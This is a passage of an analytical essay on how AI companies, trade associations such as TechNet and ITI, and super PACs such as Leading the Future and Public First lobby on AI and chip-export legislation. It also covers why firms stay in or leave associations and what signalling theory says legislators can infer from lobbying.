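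Werner (2017), in *Investor Reaction to Covert Corporate Political Activity*, studied an accidental disclosure of donors to a nonprofit controlled by the Republican Governors Association. The nonprofit didn't have to name its donors, but in September 2014 the New York Times published a list of 91 corporate donors, 66 of them publicly traded. Werner found that the traded companies' shares rose on average relative to the market, and rose more in heavily regulated industries. Shares fell for companies that had recently faced a shareholder resolution asking them to disclose their political spending.

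A later study found the opposite average result. *Reexamining investor reaction to covert corporate political activity* (Minefee, McDonnell and Werner, 2021) applied the same design to a 2011 leak about the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative nonprofit that drafts model bills for state legislators. According to Texas McCombs' *Companies Take Risks When Making Secret Political Contributions*, more than 59 percent of 169 publicly traded sponsors had negative returns, and average losses ranged from 0.06 to 2.66 percent depending on the period measured. The losses were larger for companies with more liberal employees.

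Werner argues this is because investors saw money for the governors' group as buying access, while ALEC was already controversial over gun and voting laws. That is plausible, but hard to test with only two leaks. The studies agree more on shareholder resolutions. In both, investors reacted worse to companies whose shareholders had asked for disclosure.

Neither leak involved a trade association, and neither study checked whether the companies had said the opposite in public. The studies suggest that hidden spending can benefit a company but is risky if the recipient has a bad reputation. Trade associations may carry less of this risk because, according to Texas McCombs, people see lobbying through them as more open and honest.

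Companies also change their political spending when they are under scrutiny. McDonnell and Werner's *Into the Dark* used a database of boycotts and found that after a boycott, companies' political action committees gave less to candidates, but their chief executives gave more of their own money and the companies spent more on lobbying. This matters for AI because one of the industry's most controversial political donations came from an executive.

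### Technology companies that dissented in the open

Technology companies have sometimes openly contradicted their associations over climate policy. When California considered making large companies disclose climate information, the state's chamber of commerce fought the bill. According to Meager, many of its members, including Salesforce, Microsoft and Google, publicly backed it. Deborah McNamara of ClimateVoice, a campaign group, thinks the bill might have failed without them.

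In 2009, senior executives of the US Chamber of Commerce opposed the Environmental Protection Agency's efforts to curb carbon emissions. Several companies, including Apple, left within two weeks and publicly gave the Chamber's comments on climate as their reason. Apple had clearly not arranged for the Chamber to take this position, though it was objecting to the Chamber's opposition to a regulator more than endorsing a particular bill.

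Former sustainability chiefs at three large technology companies told Meager that they regularly felt their associations misrepresented their companies' views. One of them blamed a few members, typically fossil fuel companies, for which climate policy was "existential", while for most other members it was only "nice to have". On this account, the technology companies lost to members that cared more. Sustainability chiefs would naturally prefer this explanation to one that blamed their own colleagues, but it fits the California case well.

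### What research on AI lobbying has found

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, relies mainly on 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts came from government, academia and civil society, and none worked for a company that developed general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which ones mattered most. In 15 interviews, experts identified agenda-setting, which means influencing what policymakers discuss and how they frame it. In 13, they identified advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, and in 10 they mentioned influence through academia.

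A congressional staffer said trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI. Two European experts thought larger companies may have more control over associations' decisions. Another expert called industry consensus "by far the biggest channel of influence". Associations can make a position look like a consensus when it isn't.

These answers make the accusation more plausible, but each is an impression from one or two people. Most of the experts also didn't think industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, in the sense of making it serve private interests over public ones.

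Wei and colleagues write that many companies that support regulation in public are "often much less supportive in private". They cite two press articles for this rather than their interviews. One appears to be TIME's story about OpenAI's lobbying documents in Brussels, so the claim adds little to what was already known about OpenAI. Those documents also showed OpenAI lobbying directly rather than through an association.

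A 2026 study looked for similar behaviour in 100 news stories about the EU AI Act negotiations and the AI summits in the UK, South Korea and France. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, researchers at four universities searched the stories for "corporate capture", in which public bodies come to act for companies instead of the public. They identified 27 patterns of it and found 249 cases. Arguments that regulation stifles innovation were among the most common.

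The method can show which arguments were common in the news, but it isn't well suited to finding covert lobbying, because journalists can't report what they don't know about. An executive who argues that a law would stifle innovation may believe it, and a company that makes the argument under its own name isn't hiding its opposition.

The best evidence on shared lobbyists comes from *Generative Influence*, a report by Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) for the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen. They searched federal disclosures for lobbying on artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles or data centres, and found 3,570 lobbyists in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists. They note that companies, trade associations and non-profits often hire the same lobbyists. Counting each lobbyist once per client gives 6,110, an average of about 1.7 clients per lobbyist on these issues.

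| Client | Lobbyists on AI issues, 2025 |
|---|---|
| US Chamber of Commerce | 91 |
| Microsoft | 63 |
| Meta | 55 |
| Amazon | 48 |
| Google | 45 |
| ITI | 45 |

Tanglis and O'Grady don't report which companies shared lobbyists with which associations. The same disclosures could show this, for instance if someone checked whether any lobbyist worked for both Google and ITI in the same quarter. But the disclosures cover only federal lobbying, and most of the bills on which companies and associations disagreed were in the states. The table also suggests that the largest companies don't need associations to reach Congress. If they are using associations to oppose popular rules, the more likely reason is that the letter carries the association's name instead of their own.

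### Testing the accusation on four AI companies

In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic both backed a bill whose audits TechNet criticised, but they probably didn't use TechNet to oppose it. Both companies testified for the bill and had hired lobbyists in the state capital, which suggests they wanted it to pass. TechNet was also the mildest of the associations that objected, and no published paper shows that either company asked it to object.

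OpenAI has also taken unpopular positions under its own name. It opposed California's SB 1047, it objects to the Massachusetts evaluations, and it backed an Illinois bill that would have shielded developers from liability. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that OpenAI dropped its support for the liability shield in the weeks after its employees expressed disappointment. If OpenAI routinely used associations to hide its unpopular positions, it would have let one of them ask for the shield. OpenAI's 2022 paper to the European Commission shows that it can be less enthusiastic about regulation in private than in public, but it wrote that paper itself instead of going through an association.

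Anthropic comes closest to failing one of the tests on SB 1047, because the changes it requested overlapped heavily with the associations' complaints. But TechNet had signed those complaints before it announced Anthropic as a member, Anthropic made its requests in a letter that legislators could read, and the two organizations' positions then moved in opposite directions. It is therefore unlikely that Anthropic was steering TechNet. The federal draft that Anthropic's lobbyists circulated in 2026 raises more doubt about whether its private requests match its public reputation, but no association was involved in that draft.

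Google is a different case because it seldom publicly supports the bills its associations fight. It criticised SB 1047 and the Massachusetts evaluations under its own name, and it isn't known to have taken a position on the three state bills that became law.

Google may still have been glad to let the associations oppose AI bills for it. One of its executives sits on TechNet's Executive Council, so Google could probably have objected to TechNet's positions if it had cared enough. Its link to Chamber of Progress, whose founder, Adam Kovacevich, is a former Google policy executive, is weaker evidence. People who have worked in the same policy team often agree without being given instructions, and Chamber of Progress says that its corporate partners have no vote or veto. Google has also dissented in public over climate disclosure in California, so its silence on AI bills makes it somewhat more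 likely that it agrees with the associations.

Meta has been more openly critical. It raised concerns about SB 1047, refused to sign the European code of practice and endorsed Senator Cruz's package under its own name. It came closest to praising a rule that its association fought when it made a lukewarm remark about SB 53, but it did so after the vote, and the remark was compatible with CCIA's position. The Future of Life Institute claims that Meta opposed the RAISE Act through affiliated groups. If it did, it was lobbying quietly but not contradicting itself, because it isn't known to have supported the Act in public.

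### Super PACs and other outside groups

A company could also use a super PAC or a political nonprofit to oppose rules it supports in public. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Super PACs have to name their donors, but some political nonprofits don't.

The best-known AI super PAC is Leading the Future, which started in August 2025. Its stated mission is to oppose "policies that stifle innovation" (WYSU, 2026), and it wants national rules to override state ones. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) lists the group's main donors as Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, who gave $25 million together.

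Leading the Future's most controversial target was Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan in 2026. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June Democratic primary. OpenAI, whose president helped fund the group, had expressed support for the RAISE Act when the governor signed it six months before the primary.

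This is the closest match to the accusation among AI companies, but it depends on how far Leading the Future acts for OpenAI. OpenAI says the group doesn't act for it at all. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on 1 June 2026, the company wrote that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". It said that it had given nothing to any super PAC, that Brockman had acted in a personal capacity, and that it neither directed Leading the Future nor had visibility into its operations.

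The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, doesn't believe this and calls the super PAC the "brainchild" of Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs. OpenAI says only that the organisers consulted Lehane when setting it up and that he has no current involvement. Transformer reports that people in AI policy think Lehane chose Josh Vlasto, one of the super PAC's two leaders, and that neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when asked.

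Nathan Leamer runs Build American AI, a nonprofit affiliated with Leading the Future that doesn't have to disclose its donors. In a May text message reported by Transformer, he wrote that four entities were funding his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later said that the corporate funders "all have a say", though they dealt directly with Vlasto and his co-leader, Zac Moffat. A spokesperson for Leading the Future replied that OpenAI had never funded it or any affiliated group, and that Moffat and Vlasto alone made the decisions. OpenAI also denied that it or the Brockmans had given anything to Build American AI.

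Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman, which would explain the first message but not fully explain the second, unless Brockman himself had a say. Leamer's account is some evidence because he ran one of the groups, but he got his money through Leading the Future and may not have known exactly who had given it. Outsiders can check the denial against the super PAC's donor list, but they can't do the same for Build American AI.

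The groups' positions also changed at about the same time as OpenAI's. In 2025, Leading the Future and Build American AI ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption of state AI laws. After OpenAI endorsed the Illinois audit bill, Build American AI endorsed it too, though only once it had passed. Leading the Future came out in favour of the RAISE Act even while it was spending millions against Bores. OpenAI may have influenced the groups, but they could also have been responding to both laws' popularity with legislators. If OpenAI did influence them, it moved them towards laws it supported in public, contrary to the accusation.

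Transformer reports that Andreessen Horowitz backs the American Innovators Network, the coalition of small AI companies that opposed the audits in Illinois. This is consistent with the firm's public position, since it has long argued against state AI laws in its own name. But a legislator who heard the network speak for startups with few lawyers might have wanted to know that a large venture capital firm backed it.

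Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, reports that Leading the Future had expected another $25 million from the couple in 2026. In June, Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give more and felt terrible that the group kept reflecting on the company. A group of OpenAI employees said in July that they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC. McDonnell and Werner's research on boycotts shows that executives' donations can grow as their companies' committees give less, but it can't establish that Brockman was giving on OpenAI's behalf. The employees' reaction does show that calling a donation personal doesn't stop people from associating it with the company.

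Anthropic's link to its side of the contest is more direct. Fortune (2026) reports that the company itself gave $20 million to Public First, a network that wants stronger safeguards and was set up to counter Leading the Future. Public First's head, Brad Carson, denies that the network is an Anthropic tool and says it had raised $30 million from non-governmental organisations before Anthropic contributed. On those figures, Anthropic's contribution made up 40 percent of the combined total. Public First supports the kind of regulation that Anthropic supports in public, so the network's spending is not evidence of hypocrisy by Anthropic.

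Public First spent about $15 million backing Bores, by Stan's count. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, puts the total from all super PACs backing him at $19 million. Bores still lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety and had $10 million of support from Michael Bloomberg. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that both sides were partly signaling to other politicians. In his view, Leading the Future wanted to warn them that it would target anyone who led a push for AI regulation without the industry's input, while Public First wanted to show such people that it would support them.

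The title of Rogelberg's article treats Leading the Future as OpenAI's proxy, which goes further than the evidence allows. Andreessen and Horowitz gave two-thirds of the $75 million that came from the group's three largest donors. Their long opposition to state AI laws would explain the campaign against Bores even if OpenAI played no part in it.

Meta has its own political committees, including the American Technology Excellence Project, a super PAC for state elections that it launched in 2025. Meta announced that it was funding the committee, so it isn't using the committee to hide its views.

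### How much of the accusation holds up?

The chance that either OpenAI or Anthropic used TechNet to oppose the Illinois audits is low, perhaps 5 percent, mainly because both companies worked so openly for the bill. The lack of incriminating papers is very weak evidence, since such papers would probably have stayed private anyway. The companies may not have tried very hard to change TechNet's position, but that is a much less serious charge.

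It is more likely than not, with moderate confidence, that Google and Meta welcomed some of their associations' opposition to state safety bills. Both have criticised such bills themselves, and both had enough standing to object to positions they disliked. But neither company is known to have endorsed a state safety bill before it passed while its association was opposing that bill. They may be using associations to avoid taking a position themselves. This can mislead legislators about who opposes a bill, but it doesn't require either company to act against its public statements.

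For OpenAI and Leading the Future, the evidence is more mixed. OpenAI's president gave the group $25 million and OpenAI's head of global affairs advised on setting it up, so the company probably had at least some informal influence at the start. There is no good evidence that OpenAI chose to attack Bores, and its employees' objections suggest that many of them would have opposed it. There is perhaps a one in five chance that the company helped direct the spending against him. An itemised list of Build American AI's donors would help test Leamer's account, and messages between Lehane and Vlasto from early 2026 would be even better evidence.

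## Why do firms stay in associations they disagree with, and when do they leave?

A company can tolerate a lot of disagreement with an association before it resigns. TechNet wanted changes to California's SB 53 and objected to the audits in an Illinois bill. Anthropic supported both bills but isn't known to have left TechNet. It did leave the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) in September 2026, because ITI was lobbying against three bills on chip exports.

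### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that a dissatisfied member of an organisation can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). A member that could easily leave has more bargaining power when it complains, but less reason to complain. Loyalty makes members put up with more before they leave, which gives their complaints time to work.

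Hirschman got the idea from Nigeria's railway, which stayed inefficient despite competition from lorries. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries, so the railway lost the people most likely to demand improvements. It could afford to lose their money because the government covered its deficits.

A large trade association may lose little income when one member leaves. In *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn* (2026), Flynn told a Senate committee that ITI represented 80 companies. If they all paid the same dues, losing one would cost ITI 1.25 percent of its dues income.

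Leaving also makes the remaining members' views more alike. Suppose an association has ten members and opposes a bill only if at least 80 percent of them agree. Seven oppose the bill and three support it, so the association takes no position. If two of the supporters resign in protest, seven of the remaining eight members oppose the bill, so the association can oppose it.

### What a company gives up by leaving

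People often say companies stay because of everything else the association does for them. Suppose a company gains $1 million a year from an association's lobbying on each of ten issues, such as tax, copyright, trade and energy, but loses $4 million a year from the lobbying on an eleventh. The company seems to be $6 million a year better off as a member.

But most of that $6 million doesn't depend on membership, because a company that has left can still benefit from whatever the association wins without paying dues. Leaving also doesn't stop the association from lobbying on the eleventh issue.

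ITI's lobbying on energy and infrastructure, for example, includes support for a bill to shorten environmental reviews, which its president, Jason Oxman, praised in *Permitting Reform is Essential to Maintain America's Technology Leadership* (30 September 2026). Faster approval of power lines and data centres would help Anthropic whether or not it paid ITI's dues. Anthropic would therefore lose less by leaving than the list of ten issues suggests.

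The decision depends on what membership itself changes. A company should leave when

H + P > B + V

where, over the whole period it expects to stay out:

- H is the harm from being associated with the position, for instance because legislators doubt the company's own statements;
- P is the value of a public break;
- B is the value of the benefits that only members get, minus the dues;
- V is the value of its influence over the association's future positions.

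Suppose a company expects that if it leaves, it will stay out for four years. Being associated with the position costs it $200,000 a year, members' benefits are worth $150,000 a year more than the dues, and its influence is worth $400,000 a year. Over four years, H is $800,000, and B and V total $2.2 million. The company should stay unless a public break is worth more than $1.4 million.

Breaking with an association over an ordinary bill is seldom worth what the company would give up. A break is most valuable shortly before a close decision on something the company cares about a great deal. A company that loses every argument inside the association gives up little influence by leaving, whereas Google would give up its executive's seat on TechNet's Executive Council.

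### The three chip bills

ITI had written to the Armed Services Committees of both chambers about the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill. According to Curi, it urged them to remove three bills that legislators planned to pass as part of the NDAA:

- **The AI OVERWATCH Act** would restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and other rival countries, and give Congress time to review export licences.
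- **The Chip Security Act** would require companies to track the AI chips they sell abroad, to help stop smuggling.
- **The MATCH Act** would push allied countries to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Its full name, as Heritage Action's *Stop Giving China Our AI Chips* gives it, is the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act.

The bills had support from both parties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act 42 to 2 in January 2026 and the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 in March, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that backs all three bills.

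Supporters of the bills wanted to make the existing export controls more durable and keep the best American chips away from China's military and AI labs. ITI argued that the bills would weaken American companies in world markets, and it called an 18-month period in the AI OVERWATCH Act "an eternity". Flynn had made a similar case for ITI in *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* before Anthropic left. He thought tracking requirements would make other countries doubt the reliability of American AI technology and buy elsewhere. He preferred to give more staff and money to the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls.

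Both arguments could be right, since a tracked chip may be harder to smuggle and harder to sell. The answer depends on how many buyers would choose another supplier and how good that supplier's chips would be.

Anthropic supported all three bills and has a commercial interest in them, because Chinese labs with fewer chips would be weaker competitors. But OpenAI and Google compete with the same labs, and neither is known to have left ITI. Anthropic also had a reason to avoid this dispute. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) describes Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker and an ITI member, as one of Anthropic's major backers.

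ITI had helped Anthropic only six months earlier. On 4 March it wrote to the Pentagon with concerns about the decision to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Twelve days later it joined the other associations in filing a brief in Anthropic's lawsuit, as TechNet (2026) announced. But CCIA joined that brief too, and Anthropic isn't known to be a CCIA member, so it may not have needed to pay dues to get this kind of help.

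### ITI's claim of a consensus

An ITI spokesperson told Curi that Anthropic was leaving because of the "broad consensus position of the ITI membership" that the three bills should not advance in the NDAA. The spokesperson added that the wider business community shared this view.

The spokesperson's claim of a broad consensus may well be true, because 79 companies out of 80 would be one. But the spokesperson didn't say how many members had endorsed the letter. ITI's members include software and services companies, some of which probably have little direct stake in chip exports. If those companies simply didn't object, ITI could call the result a consensus even if most of its members hadn't thought much about the bills.

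In a September 2025 letter that also warned against burdensome limits on chip exports, ITI called itself "consensus-driven" and said the letter reflected its members' collective opinions, not the position of any one company. ITI came closer to speaking for each member a year later, when it said its membership was aligned.

Anthropic's exit made ITI's claim more accurate, since Anthropic was the only member known to have publicly disagreed. It isn't known whether Anthropic tried to change the letter before leaving, or whether any other member tried to.

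### What became of the bills

The bills were doing well before Anthropic left. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported on 15 July that all three would be in a package of amendments to the Senate's version of the NDAA. The White House still opposed them, according to Semafor, although Curi reports that it had also given technical assistance on them, which an administration can do even for a bill it would prefer to stop.

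In November, news organisations reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent, and Nvidia opened an investigation. Lawmakers and advocates said the news made Congress more likely to act on the bills, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access* (2026).

Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the bills on 3 December. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico calling this a significant endorsement. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last legislator whose approval the sponsors needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the bills but had not released the final text by 4 December.

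The version Faisal describes would stop Nvidia from selling chips as capable as its Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. Negotiators softened the MATCH Act so that equipment makers would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, instead of facing a complete ban.

ITI therefore looks likely to lose, but Anthropic's exit probably contributed little. The bills were already in the Senate package when Anthropic left, and the Nvidia scandal came later. At most, the exit made it harder for ITI to tell undecided legislators that the whole industry agreed.

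### Why chips and not audits?

Anthropic probably stayed in TechNet through both state disputes. If it did, something about the chip dispute must have been different.

Anthropic may have cared more about chips. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, lobbied on the subject himself. In February 2026 he met Senator Elizabeth Warren on the day she said she would introduce a bill with Senator Banks to ban some chip sales to China, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026). But Anthropic presents safety regulation as central to its purpose, so it seems unlikely to have regarded the state bills as minor.

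TechNet's position was also closer to Anthropic's than ITI's was. TechNet asked for amendments to SB 53 and criticised one requirement of the Illinois bill, while ITI wanted Congress to drop three bills that Anthropic supported. A member can more easily tolerate a request for changes than a campaign against entire bills it supports.

Timing probably mattered too. ITI had already argued against chip restrictions in September 2025, so unless Anthropic joined after that, disagreement alone doesn't explain why it left a year later. By then, Congress was close to a decision. Anthropic's exit became public shortly after ITI sent its letter, and before the Senate returned from its summer break on 14 September.

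ITI's lobbying also had a realistic chance of succeeding. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, had lobbied to remove a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the defence bill. Banks later told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to oppose it. In Illinois, by contrast, the audit bill was heading for a unanimous House vote and legislators were ignoring TechNet's complaint, so Anthropic had little to gain by punishing TechNet for it.

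Publicity is a weaker explanation, because leaving TechNet over a safety law would also have attracted attention. But in Illinois Anthropic had other ways to make its position known, and its lobbyist told a committee that it supported the bill. By the time ITI sent its letter to Congress, the hearings on the chip bills were mostly over, and resigning was a quick way for Anthropic to tell legislators that it didn't share the letter's position.

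The size of the disagreement and how soon a decision was due together seem to explain the difference best. On that explanation, Anthropic should also be willing to leave TechNet if TechNet campaigned to repeal a whole federal safety law shortly before a close vote. If Anthropic stayed, a special concern about chips would seem the better explanation.

### Earlier exits

Other associations have seldom changed course soon after losing members. In 2009, while the US Chamber of Commerce was fighting federal climate regulation, one of its officials called for a public trial of climate science. The Californian utility PG&E announced on 22 September that it was leaving. Two more electricity companies, PNM Resources and Exelon, followed, and Apple resigned on 5 October. Some of these companies also had commercial reasons to leave. Exelon, for example, owned the country's largest fleet of nuclear plants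 and would have gained from a price on carbon.

The Chamber kept fighting climate regulation, and in 2010 it went to court to challenge the Environmental Protection Agency's finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public. It didn't endorse a market-based approach to cutting emissions until 2021. By then, many of its remaining members had set their own climate targets.

The American Petroleum Institute changed its position faster. The French oil company Total left in January 2021, partly because of the Institute's views on carbon pricing, and the Institute endorsed carbon pricing in March. However, Joe Biden had become president in between, and BP, Shell and other large members that stayed were asking for the same change. Pressure from these members may have influenced the Institute more than Total's exit did.

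The Internet Association, which represented Google, Facebook and Amazon along with many smaller companies, shut down at the end of 2021, shortly after Microsoft and Uber withdrew. It had largely avoided antitrust policy, which divided its biggest members from smaller ones that wanted protection from them. This limited conflict, but it made membership less worth paying for because antitrust was the issue many members cared about most. Exits can do much more damage when the companies that leave pay large dues and the association is already short of money.

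Snap, which owns the messaging app Snapchat, is a less certain example of a firm leaving over a disagreement. In January 2024 it endorsed the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal bill that NetChoice opposed and continued to oppose. But it isn't well established when or why Snap left NetChoice, so the bill may not have been the reason. The endorsement is better evidence that a company can support a bill its association opposes without resigning.

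These cases are a biased sample, because companies that leave quietly and associations that give in to private threats don't make the news. Threatening to leave may well work better than publicly resigning, because the association can still keep the member by changing its position.

### Steps short of leaving

Public dissent is the most common alternative to leaving. OpenAI and Anthropic used it in Illinois, and in 2009 General Electric and Johnson & Johnson said the US Chamber didn't speak for them on climate, but they remained members. A company that dissents keeps the benefits of membership and its influence, though it may annoy the association's staff and other members.

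Nike went a little further that year by resigning from the Chamber's board. It remained a member, saying it wanted to argue for climate legislation from inside. It gave up some influence to make its objection more noticeable.

A company can also dissent in private. Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia told him it could meet the Chip Security Act's tracking requirement, which the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had publicly called "potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to requests for comment. Nvidia may still have thought the requirement was a bad idea, but if Foster is right, it contradicted its association's technical claim in private without correcting it publicly.

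Abstaining on the record is more open. Trade associations' court briefs sometimes include a footnote saying that a named member took no part, and an association could do the same in a letter about a bill. This would be more useful than NetChoice's footnote, which says only that it does not necessarily represent its members' views, because it would identify who had stayed out. Associations have a reason to avoid this, since a letter against audits would be much less persuasive if a footnote said that the companies facing those audits had taken no part.

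A company could withhold the share of its dues that pays for lobbying. American tax rules generally require associations to tell members what that share is, because members can't deduct it. The effect of withholding it would usually be small. If an average TechNet member withheld half its dues, TechNet would lose about 0.5 percent of its revenue. An association would find it much harder to ignore a few of its largest members withholding dues together.

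Members can also organise inside the association and set a deadline. The Good Lobby (2025), a non-profit that promotes responsible lobbying, published four chatbots' advice on what a company should do when its association works against its stated values. They broadly recommended trying to change the association first and leaving if that failed. ChatGPT suggested forming a coalition of members and treating 60 days without a change of policy as failure. The chatbots' agreement is poor evidence that this works, but a deadline makes a threat to leave more credible. A 60-day deadline would be too slow for a state bill that moved as fast as the Illinois one.

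Finally, a company can join or fund a rival group while keeping its old membership. Nike helped start a business coalition supporting climate legislation the year before it left the Chamber's board. Anthropic's $20 million for Public First has a similar purpose, although Public First is a political network, not a trade association. A rival trade association for frontier developers that want stricter rules would have very few possible members, and OpenAI and Anthropic would disagree about its position on the Massachusetts evaluations.

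## What can a legislator learn from a firm's or an association's position?

A legislator who hears from a company and its association on the same bill usually wants to know whether the bill would work, and may also want to know whether the company really hopes it will pass. Companies and associations know more than she does about what an audit costs or how long it takes to prepare for one, but they have a stake in her decision. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem since the 1980s, treating lobbying as a way for informed groups to give legislators information they lack.

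### When talk is cheap

Registering opposition costs an association almost nothing, whether or not the opposition is sincere. Economists call statements like this cheap talk. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) found that when an informed sender and a receiver want somewhat different things, the sender can use cheap talk to credibly report only a range that contains the truth. The closer their preferences are, the more informative the report can be.

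Suppose a legislator has to decide how many months developers should get to prepare for audits. As far as she knows, the right number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20. A developer knows the right number but always wants two months more. If she believed any exact number the developer gave, it would add two months to the right number, so she can't take exact numbers at face value.

The developer can still credibly say whether the right delay is under or over six months. The legislator would then choose the middle of the reported range, either 3 months or 13. If the right delay is 5 months, the developer wants two months more, or 7. Since 3 is closer to 7 than 13 is, the developer does best to report the lower range truthfully. A developer that wanted only one extra month could credibly distinguish three ranges, while one that wanted five or more extra months couldn't say anything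 the legislator should believe.

A legislator learns little from the opposition of an association that dislikes nearly all state regulation, however detailed its letter is. She can learn more from a company whose aims are closer to her own.

A legislator can check some of the claims in a firm's or an association's letter. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) studies senders who combine cheap talk with messages in which misreporting hurts the sender. A letter to a committee usually mixes the two. The sender risks nothing by writing "oppose", but anyone can compare a claim about what a clause requires with the bill. NetChoice wrote to the Illinois House that auditors would have to apply a ban that the audited section didn't contain. A legislator who noticed that error had reason to be more sceptical of the letter's other claims, including the ones she couldn't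 check.

### Why unexpected advice tells more

A biased adviser is most informative when the advice goes against the bias. The political scientist Randall Calvert showed in 1985 that a rational decision maker may prefer advisers who share her leanings, even when biased advice is no easier to get than neutral advice. Myers (1998) applied this to foreign policy in *When biased advice is a good thing*. If an adviser who usually favours a kind of policy recommends against it, a leader gets a warning that a neutral adviser couldn't give.

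A legislator can use Bayes' rule to work out how much an association's position should change her estimate that a bill is unworkable. The rule compares how often she would see some evidence if a claim were true with how often she would see it if the claim were false. As an invented example, suppose an association opposes 95 percent of unworkable bills and 85 percent of workable ones, and she thinks a new bill is equally likely to be either. The association's opposition should then raise her estimate that the bill is unworkable from 50 percent to about 53 percent.

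Out of 100 unworkable bills and 100 workable ones, the association opposes 95 and 85, or 180 in total. A bill it opposes therefore has a 53 percent chance of being unworkable (95 out of 180), compared with 50 percent for all 200 bills. Of the 20 bills it doesn't oppose, 5 are unworkable, or 25 percent. The association's opposition should therefore barely change the legislator's mind. Its silence should change her mind a lot, but she will see it for only one bill in ten.

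A legislator can learn something from an association's silence only if the association knew about the bill and had time to respond. The Illinois audit bill moved so quickly that an association might have said nothing because it couldn't respond in time.

Several weak objections could together be stronger evidence against a bill. If six associations like the one in the example judged a bill independently and all opposed it, the chance that it was unworkable would rise from 50 to 66 percent. The six associations that objected in Illinois shared some members and some wording, so their combined opposition was weaker evidence than six independent opinions would have been.

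Calvert's argument also suggests that a legislator who generally favours safety laws should worry more about criticism from others who favour them. She expects TechNet to complain, so its complaint won't often change her vote. Charlie Bullock wanted a federal safety law, so his view that the June draft of the FRONTIER Act was worse than no law should have concerned her more.

In theory, a leader can sometimes do better by consulting fewer advisers. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, modelled a leader who can consult an adviser who shares her politics, a better-informed but more biased one, or both. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may do better to drop the friendly adviser, because this keeps the informed one truthful. If the bias grows further, she should drop the informed adviser and consult only the friendly one.

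A leader with no other advice probably reacts strongly to what she hears, so an adviser who exaggerates may get a stronger reaction than they wanted. A committee can't easily refuse to hear witnesses, but a bill's sponsor can choose whom to invite to private negotiations.

### What costly lobbying shows

Lobbying can be informative even when the lobbyist always wants the same outcome, as long as the lobbying costs something. Potters and van Winden (1992) showed this in *Lobbying and Asymmetric Information* for an interest group that knows more than the policymaker about a policy's effects.

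Suppose a company knows whether a rule would cost it $1 million or $10 million. A legislator doesn't know, but she would drop the rule if convinced the cost was $10 million. If a lobbying campaign costs $3 million, only a company with $10 million at stake would pay for it, so the legislator can infer the cost of the rule from the campaign. If a campaign cost $12 million, the company wouldn't run one in either case.

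Suppose a legislator doesn't know whether a proposed rule would cost a company $1 million or $10 million, and the company can lobby against it for $200,000. If she always gave in to lobbying, the company would lobby in either case. But if she gave in only one time in five, a company facing a $1 million cost would expect to gain exactly what it spent, and might not bother. A company facing a $10 million cost would expect to gain $2 million and would always lobby. So a legislator who doesn't always give in can learn something about the cost even from inexpensive lobbying.

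Lohmann (1993), in *Information, Access and Contributions*, reached a similar result for political contributions. Groups whose interests match those of a policymaker's constituents get access without paying and report truthfully, while groups with conflicting interests must pay to be believed. In a model that Rasmusen (1993) describes, the government can choose how much lobbying costs and should set the cost high enough to make false claims unprofitable.

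A committee could ask any company that calls a rule unaffordable to submit an itemised estimate under oath. This would be easier for a truthful company than for one that had exaggerated. However, a startup with a genuine complaint about a $50,000 cost might not be able to afford lawyers to help prepare the estimate.

Costly lobbying shows how much a company has at stake, not whether a rule is bad. Nvidia's heavy spending against a restriction on chip exports suggests that it expected the restriction to cost it a great deal, but supporters of the restriction already believed it would reduce Nvidia's sales.

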